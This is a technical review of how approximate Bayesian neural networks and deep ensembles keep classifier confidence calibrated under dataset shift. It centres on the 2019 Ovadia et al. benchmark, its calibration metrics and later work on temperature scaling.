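# Comparing approximate Bayesian networks and deep ensembles under dataset shift

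## Methods, kinds of shift and measures of uncertainty

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Anyone who acts on the predictions needs this reliability, but ordinary networks often lack it, usually because they are overconfident. Poor calibration matters most under dataset shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Shift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration worsens as such shift increases.

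Two families of methods aim to improve a neural network's confidence estimates. Approximate Bayesian networks treat the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as uncertain and average the predictions of many plausible settings. Deep ensembles take a simpler approach and average the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Since 2019, several studies have compared the two families on shifted data. They do not all rank the methods alike, partly because they counted different things as shift and used different scores.

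### The posterior and the Bayesian model average

Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the training data well. Papers label the result "vanilla", "deterministic" or MAP (maximum a posteriori); "single network" will do for all three. The Bayesian approach keeps every setting and counts each in proportion to its plausibility. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $D$ for the training data, and $p(\theta)$ for the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

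$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is then the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid D)$$

Nobody can compute the integral for a network with millions of weights, so people use the sum on the right instead. They draw $S$ settings of the weights, $\theta_s$, pass the input through the network with each setting, and average the probabilities. The methods differ in how they produce the $\theta_s$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it takes so much compute that researchers mostly use it as a reference for less demanding methods.

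*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual argument for why these methods should help under shift. Parameter settings that all fit the training data will disagree about inputs far from it, so their averaged prediction will be less confident there. This is not proven, and the same paper notes that other researchers had found problems with Bayesian averaging under certain kinds of covariate shift, where the inputs change but their correct labels do not.

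The literature often describes the training loss as a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights. Training moves the weights downhill into a basin. Large networks have many basins, separated by ridges of high loss, and networks from different basins can fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) adopts the explanation by Stanislav Fort and colleagues (2020) that ensembles do well because their members land in different basins, while most Bayesian approximations stay inside one.

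### How each method produces its samples

**MC dropout.** Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages overfitting. Practitioners normally disable it at test time. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, passing the same input through the network many times with different units off each time, and averaging the outputs. Training does not change, and the extra passes can run in parallel. Descriptions differ on whether this covers one region of good weights or several. Gal and Ghahramani call their approximating distribution "highly multimodal" because each column of weights is either at its trained value or at zero. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg place the method in a single region because every sample is a thinned copy of the same trained network. Their description is more useful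 for a comparison with ensembles.

**Mean-field variational inference (MFVI).** Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, and trained both. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]$$

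where $q$ is the product of all these Gaussians and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The KL term pulls $q$ towards the prior, and the other term rewards fit to the data. At each step the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, sets $\theta=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, computes the ordinary gradient, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The network ends up with twice as many parameters. It covers one region, and covers it crudely: if two weights could both move so long as their sum stayed fixed, independent Gaussians have no way to represent that. Some papers call the method SVI, for stochastic variational inference.

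The **Laplace approximation** starts from a trained network with weights $\theta^*$ and places a Gaussian around them. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, write it as $\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,\mathcal{I}(\theta^*)^{-1})$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, a measure of the loss's expected curvature. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many, so practitioners keep only the diagonal, use a compressed form called Kronecker-factored, or apply the method to the last layer alone. A last-layer method needs no retraining and can predict in a single pass, but it covers only one region of weight space and treats the weights in earlier layers as certain.

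**SWAG.** Maddox and colleagues take a trained network and keep training it at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the basin. Once per pass through the data, they update running averages of the weights and of their squares, and store the weights' deviation from their average, keeping the last $K$ deviations. The average weights become the mean of a Gaussian. Its covariance is half the sum of a diagonal part, computed from the squares, and a low-rank part, computed from the deviations. The low-rank part captures the directions in which weights moved together, which is the advantage over MFVI. The method adds negligible computation to training but stores $K+2$ additional copies of the weights. For networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using stored statistics, those statistics must also be recomputed for each sampled network.

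**Deep ensembles.** In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the ensemble as a non-Bayesian alternative. They train $M$ networks, five by default, from different random starts and on differently shuffled data, then average their probabilities with equal weight. Each network trains on the whole training set. The older practice of training each network on a random resample (bagging) made results worse, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. An optional step, training on inputs slightly perturbed to raise the loss, helped less as the ensemble grew. Part of the motivation was doubt about dropout, since a posterior must depend on the data and a dropout rate not tuned to the data doesn't meet that requirement. Others have since interpreted the ensemble as a rough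 Bayesian model average with one sample per basin, an interpretation that Seligmann and colleagues adopt.

The original evidence for deep ensembles was good but narrow. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), ensembles beat MC dropout with the same number of passes on error and on both of the probability scores defined below. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using five networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Ten networks reached 18.7% and 0.789, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement in likelihood came with the first five. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lacked the computing power to run rival methods at that scale. Their unfamiliar inputs also all came from classes absent in training, so they did not test what happens when the classes stay the same and the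 images get worse.

Bayesian methods can also be combined with ensembles. MultiSWAG is an ensemble of SWAG models, so it covers several basins and part of the region around each. Seligmann and colleagues ensemble MC dropout, MFVI and Laplace models in the same way. The computational requirements below follow Gillis and Trappenberg and are given as multiples of those for one ordinary network, where $S$ is the number of samples and $M$ is the number of separately trained networks.

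| Method | Training | Prediction | Regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | one point |
| MC dropout | 1 | $S$ | one |
| MFVI | about 2 | $S$ | one |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus a fit afterwards | about 1 | one |
| SWAG | about 1 | $S$ | one |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | several, one point in each |
| MultiSWAG | $M$ | $S$ | several |

A comparison that sets five networks against one is therefore also a comparison of budgets.

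### Kinds of shift

Most of the experiments use synthetic corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard set, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. They fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
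- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the same test set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions and supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for validation. Ovadia and colleagues tested on 16 types, including Gaussian blur, which was meant for validation.

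With five severities, a researcher can plot a score against the amount of damage. This is nearly pure covariate shift because the labels are known not to change, but the severities range "from negligible to pulverizing", and at the far end even a person might not recognise the object. Severity is not comparable across types of corruption. Fog hides more than a change of brightness at the same level, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. They also found that newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on clean ones. Similarly, an uncertainty method may do better than others on corrupted images only because it already did better on clean ones.

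Natural shifts arise from how people collect data, as when scans come from a new hospital, wildlife pictures from a camera in another place, or satellite images from a later year. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications, has shifts of this kind, and Seligmann and colleagues argue that it suits an applied comparison better than artificially damaged data does. That seems right, but researchers cannot set the severity of a natural shift, and the mix of classes can change along with the inputs, so it is harder to tell what caused a drop in a score.

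When an input comes from a class absent from the training data, the network cannot classify it correctly, so its confidence cannot be compared with its accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this case by training on digits and testing on letters, and by training on ImageNet's dog classes and testing on its other classes. For such inputs, researchers check whether confidence drops or whether predictive entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, rises. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) more loosely, for both these inputs and heavily shifted ones from known classes.

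### Measures of quality

Suppose there are $N$ test examples and $K$ classes, and the model gives class $k$ the probability $p_{nk}$ on example $n$, whose true label is $y_n$. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the most probable class is the true one. It ignores confidence altogether. Two scores take the probabilities into account, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score, and for both lower is better:

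$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1N\sum_{n}\log p_{n,y_n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\big(p_{nk}-\mathbf{1}[k=y_n]\big)^2$$

Lakshminarayanan et al. and Ovadia et al. divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so a score of 0.000317 on ImageNet under their definition equals 0.317 under the one above.

Both are proper scoring rules. If the true class probabilities for an input are $q$, every prediction other than $q$ has a worse expected score. For example, if class A is right 70% of the time for an input, predicting 70% gives an expected NLL of 0.611. Overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score, with a prediction of 90% giving 0.765 and a prediction of 50% giving 0.693. A proper score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so a method can improve its score through either.

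The expected calibration error (ECE) tries to isolate calibration. Sort the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$ by confidence, then compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

The signed calibration error, which Seligmann and colleagues report beside it, drops the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big)$$

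A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. Without the absolute value, the bins cancel and the formula reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence. Overconfidence in some predictions can then offset underconfidence in others, although Seligmann and colleagues found that this rarely happened in practice. A weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

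It is also not a proper score, and a small example shows what can go wrong. In the example, the test data has two equally common classes. One model gives each class a probability of 50% on every input. Another always gives 99% to its chosen class and is right 90% of the time. The table also includes two variants of the second model that choose the same classes with different levels of confidence.

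| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Always 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Always 99.9% | 90% | 0.099 | 0.692 | 0.200 |
| Always 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 |

The 50% model is perfectly calibrated but useless. It scores better than the 99% model on ECE but much worse on NLL and the Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that a model returning the overall class frequencies for every input is calibrated but uninformative.

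The proper scores can also rank models differently. For the 99% model, nearly all of the NLL comes from the one prediction in ten that is wrong, since each of those has a loss of $-\log 0.01$, or 4.61. At 99.9% confidence, each mistake has a loss of 6.91. The NLL then rises almost to the level of the 50% model, but the Brier score hardly changes because squared error is bounded. A few very confident mistakes can therefore determine a ranking by NLL without affecting the ranking by Brier score.

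Temperature scaling is the cheapest way to correct confidence. A network's last layer produces one number $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a single number $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out validation data. A value above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together. Accuracy stays the same because $T$ does not change which class ranks first. In the example, $T\approx2.09$ lowers the model's confidence from 99% to the 90% shown in the table's last row. But $T$ is fitted to data that resemble the training set, and it does not adjust when the data shift. If shift cuts accuracy to 70% while the model's confidence stays at 90%, the ECE is 0.20.

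### Why disagreement lowers confidence

Averaging several networks can, in principle, lower confidence when the networks disagree. Suppose three networks give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, with the rest going to class B. Each network is 90% confident in its own answer, but their average gives A a probability of only 0.633. If all three had given A 0.9, the average would also be 0.9.

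If B is the true class, the averaged prediction gives it a probability of 0.367, for an NLL of 1.00. The members' individual NLLs are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, with a mean of 1.57. If A is the true class, the average has an NLL of 0.46, against a mean of 0.84 for the members. The average has the lower NLL in both cases because $-\log p$ is convex, so the average's NLL can never exceed the members' mean NLL. It can easily be higher than the best member's NLL, as it is when B is true, but nobody knows in advance which member will be best.

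Entropy can separate uncertainty caused by disagreement between members from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.657, and each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.332, measures disagreement and is usually called mutual information, the name Gillis and Trappenberg use. If the input really is ambiguous, three networks might all give A a probability of 0.633, which would produce the same average without any disagreement.

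Averaging helps under shift only if the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Samples from one basin may not disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because near-copies of a network tend to repeat its mistakes, and their average then stays overconfident. Averaging can also cause underconfidence, because the confidence of an average can never exceed the average confidence of its members. If each member is already well calibrated and the ensemble is at least as accurate as they are, the ensemble will tend to be underconfident.

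## The 2019 Google comparison on images, text and advertising data

Only experiments can establish how well averaging keeps confidence in line with accuracy as inputs move further from the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They wanted to know whether good calibration on ordinary test data carries over to shifted data, and whether any method does well throughout. The study predates the large pretrained models that many image classifiers start from today, and its networks are small, but researchers still reuse its protocol and later comparisons tend to start from its results.

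### Seven methods and six datasets

The team compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, MFVI and two last-layer methods. Last-layer dropout switches off only units that feed into the final layer. Last-layer MFVI places Gaussian distributions over only the final layer's weights.

| Data | Network | Shifted inputs from the training classes | Inputs from other classes |
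|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet, a small convolutional network | rotated or translated digits | Not-MNIST, a set of letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | 80 corrupted test sets | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 80 corrupted test sets | none |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | LSTM, which reads a text word by word | none | posts from ten held-out newsgroups; unrelated sentences |
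| Criteo advert clicks | network with three hidden layers | random values in some features | none |
| Bacterial DNA | convolutional network | none | 60 unseen classes of bacteria |

The 80 corrupted test sets come from 16 types of corruption at five severities. The Criteo data record whether people clicked on online adverts. Each of the 37 million examples has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The team replaced each categorical feature with a random value at a set probability, which they raised to increase the shift. This roughly imitates live advertising systems, where category labels appear and disappear over time.

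The newsgroup and DNA tests instead measure whether the network's confidence drops on inputs from classes it wasn't trained on. Ovadia and colleagues call the held-out newsgroups "shifted" data, but the network has no correct class for posts from them, so every answer it gives is wrong.

An automated search chose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate, except on ImageNet. The search maximised log-likelihood, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy, on validation data held out from the training set. No method was tuned on the shifted data used for testing. The sampling methods averaged 300 predictions per input on MNIST, 128 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, and 5 on the newsgroup posts.

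### Calibration on corrupted photographs

For CIFAR-10, the paper's appendix gives quartiles over the corrupted test sets. For example, a method's ECE exceeds its 75th-percentile value on a quarter of those sets.

| CIFAR-10, corrupted | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier, median | NLL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 1.120 |
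| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.871 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.771 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.653 |
| MFVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.823 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 1.086 |
| Last-layer MFVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 1.158 |

Calibration gets worse for every method as the corruption gets stronger. The ensemble's ECE more than triples between the 25th and the 75th percentile, and MC dropout's grows eightfold. This is partly because shift raises the error rate, which is the upper limit on an overconfident network's ECE. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points, while one that is right 55% of the time can be overconfident by up to 45. None of the seven methods lowered its confidence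 as fast as its accuracy fell, which it would have had to do to stay calibrated.

Ensembles have the best Brier score and NLL at every quartile, but they have the best ECE only under strong corruption. At the 25th percentile three methods have a lower ECE, and at the median MC dropout's is lower by 0.003, which is too small a difference to rank the two. Averaging can cause underconfidence, which may explain the ensembles' higher ECE under milder corruption, but ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so we can't confirm this from the tables. At the 75th percentile the ensemble's ECE is 0.110, well below MC dropout's 0.174 and less than half of the single network's 0.288.

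Two errors in the paper could mislead anyone who reuses these numbers. The CIFAR-10 table lists the NLL quartiles in reverse order. For the single network, it gives 2.356 as the 25th percentile and 0.578 as the 75th. This would happen if the quartiles were computed on the log-likelihood and the sign was flipped afterward. The medians are unaffected, and the ImageNet and Criteo tables have the quartiles in the right order. The second error is in the printed Brier score formula, which divides by the number of classes. That would cap the score at 0.2 for ten classes, but most of the CIFAR-10 values in the table are higher, so they must be sums over classes.

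Quartiles also don't show how much two methods typically differ on the same images. One method's median can come from a different corruption than the other's, so the difference between the medians does not measure that.

MFVI did respectably on CIFAR-10, but Ovadia and colleagues could not simply apply it to the ResNet that the other methods used. They gave Gaussian weights to only one linear layer in each residual branch (the building block of a ResNet), removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, fitted the width of the prior to the data and carefully tuned the initial weights. The MFVI row therefore describes a different and only partly Bayesian network, and nobody can tell how much of its score comes from treating weights as uncertain. There is no full MFVI result for ImageNet.

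| ImageNet, corrupted | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier, median | NLL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 | 3.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 | 2.446 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 | 2.858 |
| Last-layer MFVI | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 | 3.504 |

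Ensembles lead in every column here, including median ECE, where MC dropout was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. The row for MC dropout is odder. Its median ECE is less than half of the single network's, yet its Brier score and NLL are worse. The paper splits the Brier score in a way that helps to explain this:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty measures how mixed the labels are, so it is the same for every method. Resolution measures how far predictions move from the overall class frequencies towards the right answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. A method with better calibration but a worse total score has almost certainly lost resolution. On ImageNet, MC dropout was less overconfident but distinguished the classes less well.

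Dropout reduces a network's capacity, and the team tested it on the same ResNet-50 as the other methods, without the automated tuning. It might have done better in a wider network, which would have required more computation. In the reviews released by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, an anonymous reviewer asked for better-tuned dropout models.

Two of the paper's summaries also don't match its tables. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently" did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but on ImageNet its median Brier score and NLL are worse than those of both temperature scaling and last-layer dropout. They also write that the two last-layer methods did worse than the single network on shifted data, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout has a better median than the single network on all three scores.

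### Datasets on which the order changes

On MNIST, a different method, MFVI, did best under heavy shift. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily rotated or translated ones. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that its accuracy on shifted digits was no better than the other methods'. It scored better because it had the lowest confidence overall and was much less often confidently wrong. On letters, which no digit classifier can get right, most of the other methods still gave confident answers.

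Two reviewers asked why MFVI led on MNIST and nowhere else. The published paper describes the method as promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hard to get to work on larger datasets and on LSTMs. That would explain the poor results elsewhere, but not the success on MNIST. MFVI may do well there partly because even small networks fit MNIST almost perfectly, so the assumptions behind the posterior are close to true. Whatever the reason, Ovadia and colleagues concluded that a ranking of methods on MNIST is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets, which is a problem for the many uncertainty papers that test on MNIST first.

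The advertising data changed the order again.

| Criteo, shifted | ECE, median | Brier, median | Brier, 75th percentile | NLL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.829 |
| MC dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.577 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.552 |
| MFVI | 0.254 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 7.479 |
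| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.379 | 0.403 | 0.600 |
| Last-layer MFVI | 0.127 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.633 |

MFVI failed outright. All three quartiles of each of its scores are identical, so shift made no difference to its predictions. Its scores almost exactly match those of a model that always predicts "no click" with complete certainty. Because about a quarter of the examples are clicks, such a model would have a Brier score near 0.5 and an ECE near 0.25. This match suggests that the trained network had stopped using its inputs.

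Ensembles have the best median Brier score and NLL on Criteo, but their median ECE is slightly worse than the single network's. MC dropout has the lowest ECE, and it also overtakes the ensemble on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values are random. In the paper's breakdown of the Brier score, the ensemble loses resolution fastest as the shift grows.

This crossover has limited practical importance, because MC dropout's lead appears where both methods are already worse than a constant forecast. Giving every advert a 25% chance of a click, regardless of the data, would produce a Brier score of about 0.375. At the 75th percentile, MC dropout has a score of 0.393 and the ensemble 0.395. Even at the median, the single network does worse than the constant forecast and the ensemble only slightly better. With this much randomisation, it would be sensible to stop using the model.

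To test the methods on inputs from unknown classes, the team mixed ordinary newsgroup posts, which the classifier labelled with 95.5% accuracy, with posts from unfamiliar groups or with unrelated sentences. They then measured how accuracy changed as they kept only the more confident predictions. Ensembles did much better than the other methods, and only their entropy was consistently higher on the held-out newsgroups. The last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the single network, especially on the unrelated sentences. A plausible explanation is that their earlier layers are fixed, so if those layers map a strange text onto the features of a familiar class, every sample of the final layer receives the same misleading input.

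Ensembles again came first on bacterial DNA, followed by MC dropout and then temperature scaling. Even so, on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Somewhat surprisingly, temperature scaling had the highest entropy of all the methods when the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on photographs of house numbers. High entropy is desirable on unfamiliar inputs, but a correction that flattens every prediction produces it on familiar ones too. Ovadia and colleagues valued ensembles for combining high entropy on the house numbers with high accuracy on the images the ensembles could classify.

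### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

Temperature scaling reduced the single network's ECE on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.057 to 0.022, about as low as any method got. At the 75th percentile it still helped, but the ECE was still 0.180 because the right temperature changes with the shift.

In the earlier two-class example, a temperature of about 2.09 lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 90%, its accuracy on clean data. Suppose corruption then cuts accuracy to 60%, and the network's raw confidence falls only to 95%. The gap between its two outputs before the softmax is now $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$. Dividing by the old temperature gives 1.41, which corresponds to a confidence of 80%. Scaling has cut the overconfidence from 35 points to 20, but a confidence of 60% would need

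$$T=\frac{\log(0.95/0.05)}{\log(0.60/0.40)}\approx 7.3,$$

more than three times the temperature that the validation data gave. The analyst has no way to find this value without labelled examples of the shift.

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, observed the same pattern when they gradually sheared CIFAR-10 images. The networks became less certain as the distortion increased, as shown by their rising entropy, but accuracy fell faster and the ECE grew. To correct this, they added Gaussian noise to the validation images, at ten strengths from harmless to overwhelming, and fitted the temperature on those images. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, mean ECE over a range of unseen distortions was 0.323 without correction, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with the noisy validation set.

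Results on ImageNet were mixed. Adding noise barely changed the error of a ResNet-50 (from 0.049 to 0.050) but roughly doubled that of a VGG19 (from 0.045 to 0.093). For EfficientNet-B7, ordinary temperature scaling raised the error from 0.092 to 0.135, while the version with noise lowered it to 0.074. Adding noise adjusts the correction for degraded images, but the same temperature is still applied to clean and badly degraded images.

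In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested that limitation by treating each ImageNet corruption at each severity as a separate domain and fitting one temperature to the pooled data. The resulting model was poorly calibrated on individual domains but looked well calibrated on the pool, because overconfidence on some domains can offset underconfidence on others. Tomani and colleagues also pooled ten levels of distortion before computing each ECE, so their figures probably overstate how well calibrated the corrected networks are.

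Temperature scaling worked well on every domain when Yu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each. The correction is therefore adequate if the right temperature for an input is known, so they trained a linear regression to predict it from the network's internal features. On corruptions left out of the fitting, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 0.069 uncorrected, 0.057 with one pooled temperature and 0.046 with predicted temperatures. The method requires labelled data from several domains, and it relies on new shifts resembling those used for fitting.

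An ensemble can adjust without such data because its members' disagreement depends on the input. This made ensembles much more robust than a scaled single network on the corrupted photographs. Their ECE still rose, which shows that the disagreement did not grow fast enough to match the errors.

On Criteo, temperature scaling made the network's predictions worse. The scaled network has a higher ECE than the unscaled one at all three quartiles, and a higher Brier score and NLL. A temperature above 1 would have reduced the network's overconfidence under shift. The temperature fitted on the validation data was therefore probably below 1, which made the predictions more confident even though more of them were wrong under shift.

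### Ensemble size, width and cost

Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on blurred CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The Brier score kept improving, but most of the benefit came with the first five. For this score the pattern follows from algebra. Let $p_m$ be the vector of class probabilities from member $m$, $\bar p$ the average over all the networks that the same training procedure could produce, and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The members train independently, so the expected Brier score of an ensemble of $M$ is

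$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m-y\Big\|^2=\|\bar p-y\|^2+\frac1M\,\mathbb{E}\|p_1-\bar p\|^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $M$. An ensemble of five networks therefore achieves 80% of the improvement over a single network that an infinitely large ensemble would bring, an ensemble of ten achieves 90%, and an ensemble of 50 achieves 98%. Using five members instead of ten loses about a ninth of the benefit, which agrees well with the ImageNet likelihoods in the original ensemble paper.

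The last term is also the average disagreement between members. It grows when they make different errors on an input, so the absolute benefit of averaging can grow with shift even though the percentages stay the same. The first term is the error that all members share, which averaging cannot remove. The argument does not extend to ECE, which can rise as members are added if the averaged prediction becomes underconfident.

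Drawing more than five samples from MC dropout or MFVI on CIFAR-10 also helped little. For the last-layer methods, the number of samples hardly mattered, because their samples differ too little for averaging to help much.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that ten networks have ten times as many parameters as one, and that the extra capacity might explain the results. The published paper includes a control in which the team doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network, with and without dropout. They found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. This counts against capacity as the whole explanation, but the wider network was still much smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters in a convolutional layer roughly quadruples the weights, because both the inputs and the outputs double, so the wider network was about the size of four ordinary networks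 rather than ten. The team ran the control only on CIFAR-10, and researchers have since compared ensembles with much larger single networks.

The methods also used unequal resources in other ways. The ensemble took ten training runs and ten times the storage of MC dropout, which trained a single network. Dropout needed more computation at prediction time, with 128 passes through the network for each photograph compared with the ensemble's ten. A user who can train only once could take the dropout results as a guide and would probably lose little by using far fewer passes. But the tables don't show how the other methods would have performed with ten training runs, for instance if the team had averaged ten separately trained dropout networks.

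### Omissions and later work

The study leaves out the Laplace approximation, which the paper lists among the popular Bayesian methods, and SWAG, which appeared the same year. Its Bayesian methods are dropout and MFVI, and MFVI ran in full on only three of the six datasets, with a modified network on one of them and a useless result on another. The tables are therefore strong evidence that ensembles beat the Bayesian methods that were easy to run in 2019, but much weaker evidence about Bayesian averaging itself. One of the NeurIPS reviewers expected exact Bayesian inference, for example by HMC, to keep its uncertainty estimates intact under shift, and attributed the decline to the approximations. The study could not test this because none of its methods comes close to the true posterior.

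Later work has mostly upheld the study's measured results. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) report that their CIFAR-10 runs closely reproduce the 2019 results for the single network, MC dropout and ensembles. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still list variational networks as weaker than ensembles under shift, and they write that corrections such as temperature scaling improve calibration only on data like the training set.

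The 2019 team applied temperature scaling only to the single network, so the tables compare a corrected network with uncorrected ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested corrected ensembles as well in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new camera locations, and built ensembles of three from them. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the team used. Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, but scaling the finished average was often better on ordinary data.

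This is probably because averaging members already calibrated on ordinary data makes the ensemble underconfident on that data, and this underconfidence helps once accuracy drops. Scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that they could improve the calibration of single networks under shift by adding unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the temperature. With about one texture image for every ten ordinary ones, calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like textures. The added images sometimes worsened calibration on ordinary data, and for ensembles they often worsened it under shift too. A bigger change since 2019 is the use of classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. These were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained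 from scratch, whatever the correction, and ensembles of them gave the best calibration overall.

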